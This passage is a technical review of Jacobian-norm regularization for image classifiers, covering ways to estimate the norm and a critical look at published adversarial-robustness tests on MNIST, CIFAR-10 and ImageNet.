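The same reasoning applies when a random vector multiplies $J$ on the right. If $u$ is a random vector of length $d$ with identity covariance, the expected squared length of $Ju$ is $\|J\|_F^2$, as for the input noise in the first section.

Walker and colleagues describe an output-side and an input-side version. The output-side version computes $vJ$ and reuses the forward pass needed for the classification loss. The input-side version computes $Ju$, and the PyTorch function for this runs an extra forward pass.

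With Gaussian vectors, the output-side and input-side estimates have the same variance, because $JJ^\top$ and $J^\top J$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. With unit vectors, the output-side estimate has lower variance when there are fewer classes than inputs. For an MNIST classifier whose Jacobian has ten equal singular values, the output-side estimate is exact, whereas the input-side estimate has a relative standard deviation of 44%, because most of a random direction in the 784-dimensional input space lies in the null space of $J$.

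An input-side vector $u$ is in the same space as the image $x$, so one can remove the part of $u$ parallel to $x$ and estimate only the perpendicular part of $J$, which is not possible with output-side vectors. Walker and colleagues used this method for their direct penalty on misalignment. They also varied the number of projections in the MNIST comparison from the previous section, and what worked best was a single output-side projection, which GrokAlign uses as standard.

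An input-side estimate does not even require derivatives with respect to the input. For Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in each entry,

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\varepsilon)-f(x)\|_2^2 \;\to\; \|J(x)\|_F^2 \qquad\text{as } \sigma\to0 ,$$

so two forward passes and ordinary backpropagation are enough. At a finite $\sigma$ the result also depends on the slope nearby. For $f(x) = \max(0,x)$ at $x=-0.1$, the Jacobian is zero, but noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ gives a value of 0.21 because some of it crosses the kink. As an estimate of the Jacobian norm this is an error. As a training penalty it may be an advantage, since the norm at a single point misses steep stretches close by.

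### Estimating other norms of the Jacobian

The Frobenius norm of $J$ is easy to estimate because its square is the trace of $JJ^\top$. Hoffman and colleagues prefer it for this reason to the sum of the absolute values of $J$'s entries, which corresponds more closely to L∞ attacks but has no such trace formula.

The spectral norm requires a search for the direction that $J$ stretches most. *Power iteration* starts from a random vector $u$ of length $C$ and repeats two steps,

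$$w \leftarrow \frac{J^\top u}{\|J^\top u\|_2}, \qquad u \leftarrow \frac{Jw}{\|Jw\|_2},$$

until the length of $Jw$ settles at the largest singular value. For the three-class example with singular values 2 and 1, starting from $u = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$, the first round gives 1.75 and the second 1.98.

Each round needs one product with $J^\top$ and one with $J$. Backpropagation computes the first directly. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) explains how to use backpropagation to compute the second too. The vector $J^\top u$ is linear in $u$, so the gradient of $w^\top J^\top u$ with respect to $u$ is $Jw$. *Model-Aware Regularization For Learning Approaches To Inverse Problems* (2020) uses the same approach for networks that reconstruct a signal from indirect measurements.

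Once the search has found $u$, training holds $u$ fixed and reduces the length of $uJ$. The gradient is still correct because $u$ is the direction of greatest stretch, where rotating $u$ slightly does not change the length to first order.

Power iteration slows down when the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, is close to the second-largest, $\sigma_2$. Each round multiplies the unwanted component by $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2$. This factor is a quarter in the example, but if $\sigma_2$ is 99% of $\sigma_1$, halving the unwanted component takes about 34 rounds. A spectral penalty may well create this situation itself, since it pushes the largest singular value down toward the second-largest. The estimated norm is then still nearly right, but the direction, and therefore the gradient, is less certain. Cui and colleagues recommend the Lanczos algorithm, which also uses products with $J$ and $J^\top$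 and usually converges much faster. Both methods need several passes per training step, while the random projection needs one.

The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, and penalizing it favours Jacobians of low rank. Computing it directly requires the full matrix and a singular value decomposition. Scarvelis and Solomon (2024), in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, avoid this by splitting the network into two parts, $f = g\circ h$. They prove that penalizing the nuclear norm of $J$ is equivalent to penalizing

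$$\tfrac12\Big(\|J_g\|_F^2 + \|J_h\|_F^2\Big),$$

where $J_h$ is the Jacobian of the first part at $x$ and $J_g$ that of the second part at $h(x)$. The reason is that, among all ways of writing a matrix as a product of two factors, the smallest possible value of this expression is the nuclear norm. In the three-class example the nuclear norm is $2+1 = 3$. Splitting each singular value evenly between the factors, as $\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2$ and $1\cdot1$, gives both factors a squared Frobenius norm of 3, and the expression equals 3 as well.

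Random projections can estimate both terms. Scarvelis and Solomon also propose a denoising-based approximation that needs no Jacobians. In Walker and colleagues' MNIST comparison, the plain Frobenius penalty produced more alignment than the nuclear norm, which they considered a natural candidate for GrokAlign.

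## Attack tests by the authors of the penalty

Jakubovitz and Giryes presented their penalty at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2018, and Hoffman and colleagues ran their own attack tests a year later. Both groups report that penalized networks are much harder to fool than ordinary networks, and harder to fool than adversarially trained ones. The evidence for the gain over ordinary networks is fairly good, but the gain over adversarial training means little because both groups compared the penalty with a weak version of adversarial training.

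### A second phase of training

Jakubovitz and Giryes trained each network without the penalty until it was accurate and stable, then added the penalty and continued training. One can therefore add the penalty to a network that is already trained. On MNIST, adding the penalty later gave a slightly larger fooling distance than using it from the start.

Their MNIST network, from a TensorFlow tutorial, had two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. They used eight convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They set $\lambda$ to 0.1 on MNIST, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on CIFAR-100.

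The main attack was DeepFool. They divided the length of each successful change $\varepsilon_i$ by the length of the image $x_i$ and averaged over the $N$ test images:

$$\hat\rho = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\|\varepsilon_i\|_2}{\|x_i\|_2}.$$

| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.207 | 0.0121 | 0.0061 |
| Adversarial training | 0.224 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.234 | 0.0143 | 0.0076 |
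| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 0.290 | 0.0208 | not run |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.342 | 0.0342 | 0.0155 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 0.363 | 0.0603 | 0.0334 |

The Jacobian penalty alone multiplied the relative fooling distance by 1.7 on MNIST, 2.8 on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on CIFAR-100. If the values of a 32-by-32 colour image have a root mean square of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the image has an L2 norm of 27.7. The average CIFAR-10 distances then correspond to L2 changes of about 0.34 with no defense, 0.95 with the penalty and 1.67 with the penalty and adversarial training. An L∞ limit of 8/255 allows L2 changes of up to 1.74, so none of these averages rules out a successful attack within that limit.

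On CIFAR-10, adversarial training barely changed the undefended network's score, but it raised the penalized network's from 0.0342 to 0.0603 and that of the network with the cross-Lipschitz penalty from 0.0208 to 0.0404. Jakubovitz and Giryes altered their MNIST training images with DeepFool, which moves an image just past the class boundary. If they did the same for CIFAR-10, that could explain the difference. For the undefended network, the altered images lie about 1% of the image's length from the originals, so training on them can push the boundary out only slightly. For a penalized network they lie further out, so training on them can have a larger effect.

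The tables give one number per method, with no measure of variation between runs. A separate MNIST test gives some idea of that variation. Jakubovitz and Giryes combined the penalty with adversarial training and raised the share of altered images in each batch from 10% to 50% in steps of ten percentage points. The distances were 0.356, 0.371, 0.343, 0.344 and 0.369, with no clear trend. Differences of 0.02 or 0.03 on MNIST may therefore be chance, including the rise from 0.342 to 0.363 in the table. The gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are proportionally far larger.

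### Comparison with two related penalties

In DeepFool tests by Jakubovitz and Giryes, the Jacobian penalty beat the cross-Lipschitz penalty and the input-gradient penalty, which acts on the gradient of the loss, on every dataset where they were compared. However, the MNIST comparison is less clear than the table suggests.

In that comparison, only the Jacobian penalty's score includes the second training phase. The scores for the other two penalties come from training with the penalty present from the start. A second phase raises the distance from 0.234 to 0.240 for the input-gradient penalty and from 0.290 to 0.300 for the cross-Lipschitz penalty.

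These changes are small. A bigger problem is that the Jacobian penalty was set to a strength that lowered clean accuracy more than the other penalties did. At a lower $\lambda$ of 0.02, it reached a distance of 0.289 with 98.76% clean accuracy, whereas the cross-Lipschitz penalty reached 0.300 with 98.91%. At $\lambda = 0.005$, it matched the input-gradient penalty's distance of 0.240, but its accuracy was 98.96%, compared with 99.44% for the input-gradient penalty. The Jacobian penalty's lead on MNIST therefore seems to come from the strength at which it was applied, and the other penalties do at least as well at similar accuracy. The cross-Lipschitz result also fits the first-order formula for the fooling distance.

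On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty had the largest distance and the highest clean accuracy of the three, so this objection does not apply. The remaining doubt is whether a better choice of weight would have helped the other two.

### Penalizing an earlier layer

Jakubovitz and Giryes also penalized the Jacobian of earlier layers of the MNIST network. In some runs, they gave the weight matrices after the penalized layer orthonormal columns and kept them fixed, and in others they trained them as usual. The table gives relative fooling distances under DeepFool.

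| Penalized layer | Later weights | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | none | 0.207 | 0.342 |
| One layer before the logits | trained | 0.207 | 0.282 |
| One layer before the logits | fixed | 0.202 | 0.296 |
| Two layers before the logits | trained | 0.207 | 0.232 |
| Two layers before the logits | fixed | 0.176 | 0.225 |

Applying the penalty at the logits gives a 66% gain, but applying it two layers earlier, with the later weights free to change, gives only 12%. Fixing the later weights raises the 12% gain to 28%, which supports the explanation that free weights partly undo the penalty. But fixing them also makes the network less robust to begin with, and the final distance is no better.

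The layer before the logits has 1,024 units, so its Jacobian has 1,024 rows instead of 10. Because of the extra computation, Jakubovitz and Giryes had to cut the batch from 500 images to 50, which may explain some of the difference between the two penalties. The large increase in computation is also a good reason to penalize the logits. The ranking was the same under FGSM as under DeepFool, but under JSMA, which changes one pixel at a time, penalizing the layer before the logits worked better.

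### Results under FGSM and JSMA

The network trained with the Jacobian penalty was more accurate under FGSM attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than networks trained with either rival penalty or with adversarial training. Combining the penalty with adversarial training raised accuracy further. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training alone worked well against small FGSM and JSMA perturbations but made the network less robust to larger ones.

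JSMA ran for 80 rounds on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty did worse than the input-gradient penalty but better than the cross-Lipschitz penalty. Jakubovitz and Giryes attribute the weaker result to the mismatch between an L2 defense and an attack that changes only a few pixels. That mismatch cannot fully explain the result, because JSMA attacks CIFAR-10 images in the same way, and there the Jacobian penalty did better than all three other methods.

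### PGD and Carlini-Wagner tests

Hoffman and colleagues used stronger attacks and a more careful design. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, and both a plain convolutional network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, repeating each training run five times. They chose $\lambda = 0.01$ on MNIST for its clean accuracy and its resistance to random noise, without using the attack results, and kept that value for CIFAR-10. Unlike Jakubovitz and Giryes, they applied the penalty throughout training.

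On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced the Frobenius norm of the plain network's $J$ on test images from 115.1 to 4.0, about the same proportional drop as on MNIST (from 32.9 to 1.1). Weight decay alone reduced the CIFAR-10 norm to 29.4, while dropout raised it to 184.2.

The PGD attack took steps of 1/255 and kept every pixel within 32/255 of its original value on MNIST and within 16/255 on CIFAR-10. The Carlini-Wagner attack used 1,000 test images per network. All the attacked networks already had weight decay, and all except ResNet-18 had dropout. On MNIST, the penalized network resisted both attacks better than the adversarially trained one, and the network trained with both methods resisted them best.

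The fooling distance grew far less than the norm of $J$ shrank. Hoffman and colleagues write that raising $\lambda$ can typically double the distance before clean accuracy suffers much. On CIFAR-10, the norm was 29 times smaller than with no regularization and 7 times smaller than with weight decay alone. Much of this reduction must therefore have been offset by smaller gaps between the logits, or have occurred in slopes that do not affect the nearest class boundary.

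On CIFAR-10, the penalty again helped against the Carlini-Wagner attack. When Hoffman and colleagues combined it with adversarial training, the PGD results were mixed at attack sizes where accuracy was already low. They suggest this may be an artifact, because PGD overestimates the distance to the nearest misclassified point, and the penalty simplifies the loss around each image, which could make PGD's search easier. The comparison could then be biased in favor of the network trained adversarially without the penalty.

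This is plausible, because PGD is less likely to fail from vanishing gradients when the logits are smaller. Hoffman and colleagues saw such a failure with defensive distillation, which trains a network with its logits divided by a large constant. The distilled network seemed to resist FGSM and PGD, but it was fragile once they divided the logits by the same constant during the attack. The mixed result could also come from the attacks' different norms. The Carlini-Wagner attack measures L2 length, while the PGD attack has an L∞ limit, and FGSM training protects against L∞ changes more directly than a Frobenius penalty does. A stronger L∞ attack on the same networks could distinguish between the two explanations.

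The ImageNet test was much smaller. Hoffman and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 at each of four values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.001 and describe the results as preliminary. The penalized networks were more robust to PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks than the unpenalized one, though not visibly more robust to random noise. To make up for the lack of repeated runs, they used 10,000 images for the Carlini-Wagner test. Using more images measures each trained network more precisely but does not show how much results would vary between training runs. The test did not include adversarial training, so it supports only the claim that the penalty helps an otherwise undefended network.

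### How far the attacks overstate robustness

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had warned in the DeepFool paper that FGSM is too coarse for judging a defense. To cause errors on 90% of MNIST images, FGSM needed changes about five times as long as the average DeepFool change. When they fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images, measuring its robustness with FGSM exaggerated the effect of the training and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected. The FGSM results of Jakubovitz and Giryes therefore add little to their DeepFool results.

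DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point it reaches, which may lie well past the boundary or in a poor direction. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) adds a step to correct for this. After DeepFool reaches a misclassified point, the attack treats the boundary there as flat and moves to the point on it closest to the original image. The table compares the median L2 changes that several attacks found. The last column gives the smallest median from any attack in the comparison.

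| Network | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, architecture from earlier attack papers | 0.15 | not listed | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 1.36 | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| MNIST, robustly trained network | 5.31 | fooled only 4.6% of images | 1.26 |

DeepFool overstates the distance by a factor of 1.5 to 4.2. The factor varies between networks, so it may not cancel when comparing results with and without a defense. The Jacobian penalty could increase it, because DeepFool sets the length of its first step from the slope at the original image.

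Suppose the gap between two logits is 1 at an image and falls by 1 per unit of distance. The gap reaches zero at the boundary, 1 unit away, and DeepFool finds this distance exactly. Now suppose a penalty flattens the function near the image, so that the gap falls by only 0.2 per unit for the first half unit and by 2 per unit after that. The boundary is now 0.95 away, slightly closer than before. But DeepFool's first step has length $1/0.2 = 5$, which lands far past the boundary and ends the search, so the measured distance rises from 1 to 5.

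The effect is probably smaller in real networks. In the example the slope grows tenfold on the way to the boundary, but on penalized MNIST digits the norm of $J$ grew by only 75% between the original image and its DeepFool copy. DeepFool also works better on simple networks. The shortest possible change meets the boundary at a right angle, so the cosine of its angle with the boundary's normal is 1. For DeepFool's changes, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.89 on a small convolutional network but only 0.14 on ResNet-18. Jakubovitz and Giryes used networks closer to the small one.

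The CIFAR-10 gain measured with DeepFool would be entirely spurious only if DeepFool's overstatement of the distance were 2.8 times as large on the penalized network as on the undefended one. This is unlikely, especially since Hoffman and colleagues also found a gain on CIFAR-10 with an attack that minimizes the distance directly. On MNIST, a ratio of 1.7 would be enough. The direction of the DeepFool results is therefore more reliable than their size.

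The Carlini-Wagner attack is a better test but not a perfect one. Hoffman and colleagues report that on ResNet-18, with both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it failed to fool some images however far it moved them, and that they had not tuned its settings to fix this. Such failures can be very misleading. On the network in the last row of the table, the attack failed on more than 95% of the images after 90,000 gradient computations each, while two other attacks fooled every image, with median changes of 1.26 and 1.37. The part of a ResNet-18 curve where accuracy stops falling therefore gives no information about robustness, but the part at small distances, where the attack succeeds, is still useful.

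AutoAttack appeared in 2020, too late for either group to use. But Jakubovitz and Giryes could have used the Carlini-Wagner attack and PGD, since they cite the papers that introduced them. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which they also cite, had noted that the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeds with smaller changes than earlier attacks. They tested with DeepFool, FGSM and JSMA instead, which left out the attacks most likely to find a weakness.

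### The adversarial-training baselines

Jakubovitz and Giryes trained their MNIST adversarial-training baseline on DeepFool images and tested it with DeepFool, which should favor it. Its fooling distance was still only 8% above the undefended network's, and on CIFAR-10 the improvement was 2%. When they varied the share of altered images in each MNIST batch, the distance fell from 0.237 at 10% to 0.187 at 50%, which is below the undefended network's distance. They state that they report adversarial training at its best share, but the main table's figure of 0.224 is lower than the best of these results.

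Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had obtained much larger gains from the same kind of training. They trained finished networks for five more epochs on DeepFool images only, at half the learning rate. The fooling distance rose by about 50% on MNIST and by about 40% for one of their CIFAR-10 networks. Their networks differed from Jakubovitz and Giryes's, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the penalty's 66% gain on MNIST is only modestly larger than 50%. On CIFAR-100, the penalty was only 26% ahead of adversarial training even in Jakubovitz and Giryes's own table.

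Hoffman and colleagues' baseline was weak in a different way. They altered each training image with a single FGSM step of random size between 0 and 0.01. The average step was 0.005, slightly more than one of the 1/255 steps in their PGD attack. That attack could change pixels by up to 0.125 on MNIST and 0.063 on CIFAR-10, about 12 and 6 times the largest change in training. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM changes of 0.25 on MNIST five years earlier, and Mądry and colleagues had since replaced the single step with PGD. Adversarial training protects mainly against changes of the size used in training, so a network trained on such small changes was unlikely to withstand this attack.

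Neither paper therefore shows that the penalty is better than adversarial training, although both groups claim it is. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) describes the experimental evidence for gradient penalties against attacks, including the work of Jakubovitz and Giryes, as mixed. The penalty does make an ordinary network harder to fool. Both groups found this on several architectures, and the Carlini-Wagner results are the best evidence for it. Their evidence that the penalty also strengthens an adversarially trained network comes only from networks trained on DeepFool images or with tiny FGSM steps. Neither group added the penalty to PGD training, so their results don't show whether it improves a strong defense.

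## Attack tests by other researchers

The attack tests by Jakubovitz and Giryes and by Hoffman and colleagues did not establish how the penalty compares with adversarial training that uses a strong attack. Two later papers made that comparison and found that networks trained on PGD images were clearly more robust. In both papers the penalty still made ordinary networks more robust, which supports the inventors' main finding. Other researchers changed the penalty, combined it with other methods, or used it against single perturbations that fool a classifier on many images.

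### The plain penalty against PGD training

In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) asked whether training a network to have interpretable gradients makes it robust. The Jacobian penalty was a baseline, but they searched for a good penalty weight and compared networks with roughly equal loss on unaltered validation images.

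They penalized the norm, not its square, and estimated it with one random projection. Their $\lambda$ of 0.32 on MNIST is therefore not comparable with the 0.01 that Hoffman and colleagues used. On CIFAR-10 they report two penalized networks and two values of $\lambda$, 0.1 and 0.03, but don't state which network used which value. The network with the lower clean accuracy (B in the second table) presumably used 0.1.

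The attack was PGD with 40 steps. Adversarial training used only L2 perturbations, so the L∞ columns test it against attacks not used in training. The first table shows percent accuracy on MNIST for a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers.

| Training | Clean | L2, 1.5 | L∞, 0.1 | L∞, 0.2 | L∞, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5 | 78.4 | 78.9 | 9.3 | 1.7 |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.1 | 82.6 | 91.2 | 60.6 | 6.5 |
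| PGD images, L2 up to 1.5 | 99.4 | 89.9 | 96.6 | 73.0 | 5.5 |
| PGD images, L2 up to 2.5 | 98.3 | 88.1 | 94.2 | 76.4 | 10.9 |

The second shows CIFAR-10, for a wide residual network with 36.5 million weights.

| Training | Clean | L2, 0.31 | L2, 1.25 | L∞, 4/255 | L∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Jacobian penalty, network A | 85.4 | 59.0 | 3.3 | 32.3 | 2.5 |
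| Jacobian penalty, network B | 78.9 | 61.4 | 8.4 | 42.2 | 11.2 |
| PGD images, L2 up to 0.31 | 90.3 | 75.1 | 20.4 | 59.4 | 25.4 |
| PGD images, L2 up to 1.25 | 76.0 | 67.6 | 58.3 | 59.1 | 38.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the network trained on small L2 changes beat both penalized networks in every column, including clean accuracy. On MNIST, the network trained on L2 changes up to 2.5 did the same. A different balance between clean and robust accuracy would therefore not make the penalty competitive here, unless some untried value of $\lambda$ does much better than the ones Noack and colleagues chose.

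The penalty came much closer to matching adversarial training against small changes than against large ones. On CIFAR-10, network B closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary network's score and the best PGD-trained network's score for L2 changes of 0.31, and 71% for L∞ changes of 4/255. It closed only 14% for L2 changes of 1.25 and 29% for L∞ changes of 8/255. One would expect this from a method that controls the slope only at the training images. The pattern appears in both norms, so the size of the attack seems to matter at least as much as its norm.

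All the scores are probably somewhat too high. Noack and colleagues averaged accuracy over three random starts of the attack, whereas a stricter test counts an image as fooled if any start succeeds. In their printed formula for L2 PGD, each step also follows a vector of signs, which is the steepest direction under an L∞ limit but usually not under an L2 limit. If the test attack used the same steps, the L2 scores may overstate robustness more than the L∞ scores do.

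### Steering one row of the Jacobian

Noack and colleagues' own method, interpretation regularization, acts only on the row of $J$ for the correct class. It minimizes

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) \;-\; \lambda_d\cos\big(J_y(x),\,I(x)\big) \;+\; \lambda_m\|J_y(x)\|_2 ,$$

where $I(x)$ is a target map of which pixels matter. The second term turns the row towards the target, and the third shortens it. To make the targets, they took an adversarially trained network, averaged the gradient of its correct logit over 50 noisy copies of each image, and set small values to zero.

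With these targets, the method beat the plain penalty under every attack. At L∞ 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it reached 18.8% accuracy, compared with 11.2% for network B at the same clean accuracy, and 14.3% compared with 2.5% for network A. But it needs a network that has already been adversarially trained, and Noack and colleagues do not offer it as a practical defense.

It is more useful as an experiment on why the penalty works. When they shuffled the pixels of each target at random, the CIFAR-10 network scored 58.2% at L2 0.31 and 29.2% at L∞ 4/255, only slightly below network A. The shuffled targets contain no usable picture, so shortening a single row of the Jacobian seems to provide most of the full penalty's benefit. This may be because the correct class had a much longer row than the other classes in most of their networks.

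The direction of the Jacobian row accounts for the rest. Targets from an ordinarily trained network gave less robustness than the plain penalty on both datasets. In a separate MNIST test, Noack and colleagues shuffled between 10% and 100% of the target pixels. Robust accuracy fell as they shuffled more, even though the row's norm also shrank. The plain penalty likewise produced smaller Jacobian norms than interpretation regularization but less robustness, so the norm is not a reliable way to rank defenses.

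### Weighting each row by its class probability

Lin, Mittapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Likelihood Landscapes*, gave the most likely classes more weight in the penalty. Judy Hoffman co-wrote this paper and is also first author on *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, so this test is not fully independent.

They treat the classifier as a model of which images are likely, with

$$\log p(x) = \log\sum_c e^{z_c} - \log Z ,$$

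where $Z$ is an unknown constant that does not depend on $x$. In an ordinary network, this quantity drops sharply when an image changes slightly at random, and Lin and colleagues wanted to make it flatter. Its gradient is $pJ$, the average of the rows of $J$ weighted by the class probabilities. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\|pJ\|_2^2 \;\le\; C\,\|\mathrm{diag}(p)\,J\|_F^2 ,$$

and they penalize the squared norm on the right. The random-projection estimator still works, because one only has to multiply the random vector by the probabilities before the backward pass.

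For the three-class linear classifier from the first section, the plain squared norm is 10, with half of it from the correct class. The weighted version is 3.3, with 96% from the correct class. The weighted penalty therefore does little to reduce the slopes of the rival classes, although those slopes also determine where the predicted class changes.

A network can also lower the weighted penalty without becoming more robust. Subtracting $\log\sum_c e^{z_c}$ from every logit leaves all probabilities and decisions unchanged, but it makes $\log p(x)$ constant and turns $\mathrm{diag}(p)J$ into the Jacobian of the probabilities. In the example, this lowers the penalty from 3.3 to 0.24, and the penalty shrinks further as the classifier becomes more confident. A real network may not be able to perform this subtraction exactly, but training rewards any approximation to it.

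Lin and colleagues compared networks with similar clean accuracy. They set $\lambda$ for the plain penalty to 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale clothing images in ten classes. The weighted penalty had weights of 1 and 0.5. They attacked the networks with L∞ PGD, using 5 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 10 steps and a limit of 25/255 on Fashion-MNIST. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent. DDNet is a convolutional network from the work on defensive distillation, and LeNet is a small, older one.

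| Data and network | Ordinary | Jacobian penalty | Weighted penalty | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DDNet | 91.5 / 1.7 | 86.1 / 18.3 | 85.5 / 20.8 | 85.9 / 45.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.7 / 0.1 | 82.3 / 14.7 | 86.9 / 11.1 | 85.3 / 57.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 91.5 / 0.0 | 88.8 / 34.7 | 89.5 / 34.0 | 89.4 / 62.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 93.8 / 0.1 | 91.0 / 45.4 | 91.3 / 46.1 | 91.6 / 65.2 |

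The weighting raised robust accuracy in two cases and lowered it in two, by at most 3.7 points either way. The table has one number per method and no measure of variation between runs, so there is no good evidence that the weighting helps.

PGD training beat the plain penalty by 20 to 43 points, although it trained on images changed by only 3/255 and 10/255, less than half the size of the test attack. Attacks of 5 or 10 steps are short, and longer ones would probably lower all the scores.

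The flatness measurements suggest why networks trained with the penalties are less robust than adversarially trained ones. On DDNet, both penalties made $\log p(x)$ flatter around test images than PGD training did, but the PGD-trained network was more than twice as robust. In plots of the neighbourhood of an image, the penalties had flattened random directions well and the FGSM direction much less, whereas adversarial training had flattened both. This fits the earlier distinction between average noise and the worst direction.

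### Training the gradient to look like an image

Adversarially trained networks often have input gradients that resemble the image itself, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. In *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) tried to make a classifier robust by training it to have image-like gradients. They use "Jacobian" to mean the gradient of the loss, which is a single vector, and their method does not penalize its size.

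The method, JARN, is based on generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. At each step, the algorithm adds uniform noise to a training image and computes the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixels. A small adaptor layer rescales the gradient to the range of an image. The discriminator learns to separate adapted gradients from real images, while the classifier and the adaptor learn to make it mistake the gradients for real images. Using JARN only for the last quarter of training worked about as well as using it throughout.

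The theoretical case is weak. Chan and colleagues prove that the extra loss reaches its minimum when the adapted gradient at $x$ equals $x$. But a discriminator only checks whether its input looks like a training image, so a gradient that resembled a different digit could fool it equally well. They also cite an upper bound on the first-order fooling distance that grows with the alignment between image and gradient, but raising an upper bound does not force the distance itself to rise.

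On MNIST, they tested a small convolutional network with L∞ changes of up to 0.3.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 76.5% | 0% | 0% |
| With uniform noise | 98.7% | 77.5% | 0% | 0.02% |
| JARN | 98.8% | 98.4% | 98.1% | 98.1% |

An attack this large lowered the JARN network's accuracy by only 0.7 points, and 40 steps lowered it no more than 5 steps did. The network may be that robust, or its gradients may be pointing the attack in the wrong direction. The second explanation is plausible because FGSM and PGD both follow the gradient, and JARN trains how that gradient looks. An attack that uses no gradients would be a better test.

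Chan and colleagues also report that JARN is more robust than ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and that combining it with adversarial training improves robustness further. These results are not evidence about the plain penalty, which limits the size of the gradient, because a gradient of any size can look like an image.

### The penalty combined with other defenses

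Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization*, added two penalties to the loss, each with weight 0.5: the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian and a penalty on the gradient of the cross-entropy. The second penalty applies only to pixels that a saliency map marks as unimportant. They make this map with a generative network, as in JARN.

The tests used CIFAR-10 and 7 steps of L∞ PGD at 8/255. With a 20-layer residual network, the method reached 53.7% robust accuracy and 90.1% clean accuracy. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture reached 39.1% robust accuracy and 83.8% clean accuracy. Across six network sizes, the method's robust accuracy was 11 to 15 points higher than that of adversarial training.

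These would be the best results for any version of the penalty, but there are reasons to doubt them. A second table lists the same 20-layer network at 57.6% under PGD, which is its FGSM score in the first table, so one of the entries may be a copying error. It is also unclear whether the method includes adversarial training. The algorithm adds only Gaussian noise to the images, but a table caption describes a network trained "by our method with AT" (adversarial training).

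The attack itself may also have failed. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy stopped falling once the limit reached 0.5, and they take this as a sign that the defense is sound. But if pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 can turn every image the same plain grey, which reduces any classifier to chance. If accuracy levels off above chance at that limit, the attack is failing to find changes that would lower it further.

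Liu and colleagues included attacks that do not use the network's gradients. One of these, ZOO, which estimates gradients by querying the network, succeeded on 49% of 200 test images, compared with about 80% on an adversarially trained network. This gives the method some support, but they do not report how large the changes to the images were, so we cannot tell from this result whether PGD at 8/255 overstates the method's robustness.

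None of these tables has a row for the Jacobian penalty alone, so they do not show whether the selective gradient penalty adds anything to it. In the closest comparison, a Jacobian penalty plus adversarial training scores 54% under PGD, and the gradient penalty plus a layer-wise Jacobian penalty scores 57%. The standard deviations are 11 and 10 points, so the 3-point difference means little.

The first of those rows also comes closest to testing the penalty added to strong adversarial training. But the table has no row for adversarial training alone, and the description of the baselines mentions FGSM training, while other tables use PGD. These papers therefore don't test whether the plain penalty improves a PGD-trained network.

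### One perturbation for many images

Jakubovitz and Giryes's curvature argument gives no good reason to expect the penalty to help against universal perturbations, but a simple first-order argument does. If an attacker adds the same $\delta$ to $N$ images, the average squared change in the logits is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i}\|J(x_i)\,\delta\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2^2\;\frac1N\sum_i\|J(x_i)\|_F^2 ,$$

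and the average on the right is what the penalty reduces.

The same bound holds for attacks fitted to each image, but a universal attack usually falls further below it. Suppose two images have Jacobians that each have one nonzero singular value, 3, and that stretch perpendicular input directions. An attacker who changes each image separately can move its logits by 3 with a change of length 1, so the average squared movement is 9. If both images must share one change of length 1, the average is at most 4.5. A universal attack averages over images, much as the penalty does, so the Frobenius norm suits universal attacks better than attacks on single images.

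*Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) derives similar bounds from the Jacobians of the data and proposes the penalty as a defense. It reports that the penalty made networks up to four times as robust as ordinary ones while maintaining performance on clean inputs.

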